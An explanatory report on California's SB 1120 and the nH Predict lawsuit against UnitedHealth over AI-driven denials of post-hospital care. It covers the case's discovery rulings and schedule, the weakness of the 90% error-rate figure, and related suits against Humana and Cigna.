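Since January 2025, California's Senate Bill 1120 has barred insurers from letting AI decide whether to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may do that. The law has no equivalent rule for deciding whether to turn off a ventilator, presumably because legislators assumed a doctor would make that decision.

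### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known US lawsuit over care that allegedly ended because of a prediction is about insurance coverage, not intensive care. It concerns nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. The program estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing her with about six million others.

Potter (2026), a critic of the industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. Potter also reports that naviHealth set a target in 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the program's estimate, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

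The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the complaint. The 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. For every 10,000 denials, that means 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, and patients probably appealed when they had a strong case. The error rate of a futility flag has the same weakness, because most of the possible mistakes are never discovered.

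UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that federal law displaced several of the plaintiffs' state claims, but their contract claims survived. UnitedHealth's policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs say it used AI instead. For these claims, they do not have to prove that anyone would have lived or recovered, a requirement that would defeat most claims over a futility flag.

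In the same order, dated 9 March 2026, the court made UnitedHealth hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its makers designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The court also cited a Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's denials of this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But the court let the company withhold the program's data, rules and source code because it did not think they were relevant to a claim about a broken promise over who makes decisions. A family claiming that a flag was badly designed would need that material and would have a stronger argument for getting it.

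The court has not ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed on behalf of all affected patients, and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed since 1 September, when the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) extended one deadline for expert evidence and told both sides to propose changes to the others. The entry also let UnitedHealth add a defence, which UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) identifies as the filed rate doctrine. This doctrine limits lawsuits that would in effect change a price filed with a federal regulator.

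Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. A separate case against Cigna alleges that a different system let the insurer's doctors reject claims in batches, about one a second. If that is true, a doctor's name on a decision is weak evidence that a doctor made it. A hospital that says its doctors, not its software, decide when to stop treatment should be able to show what each doctor checked after the flag appeared.
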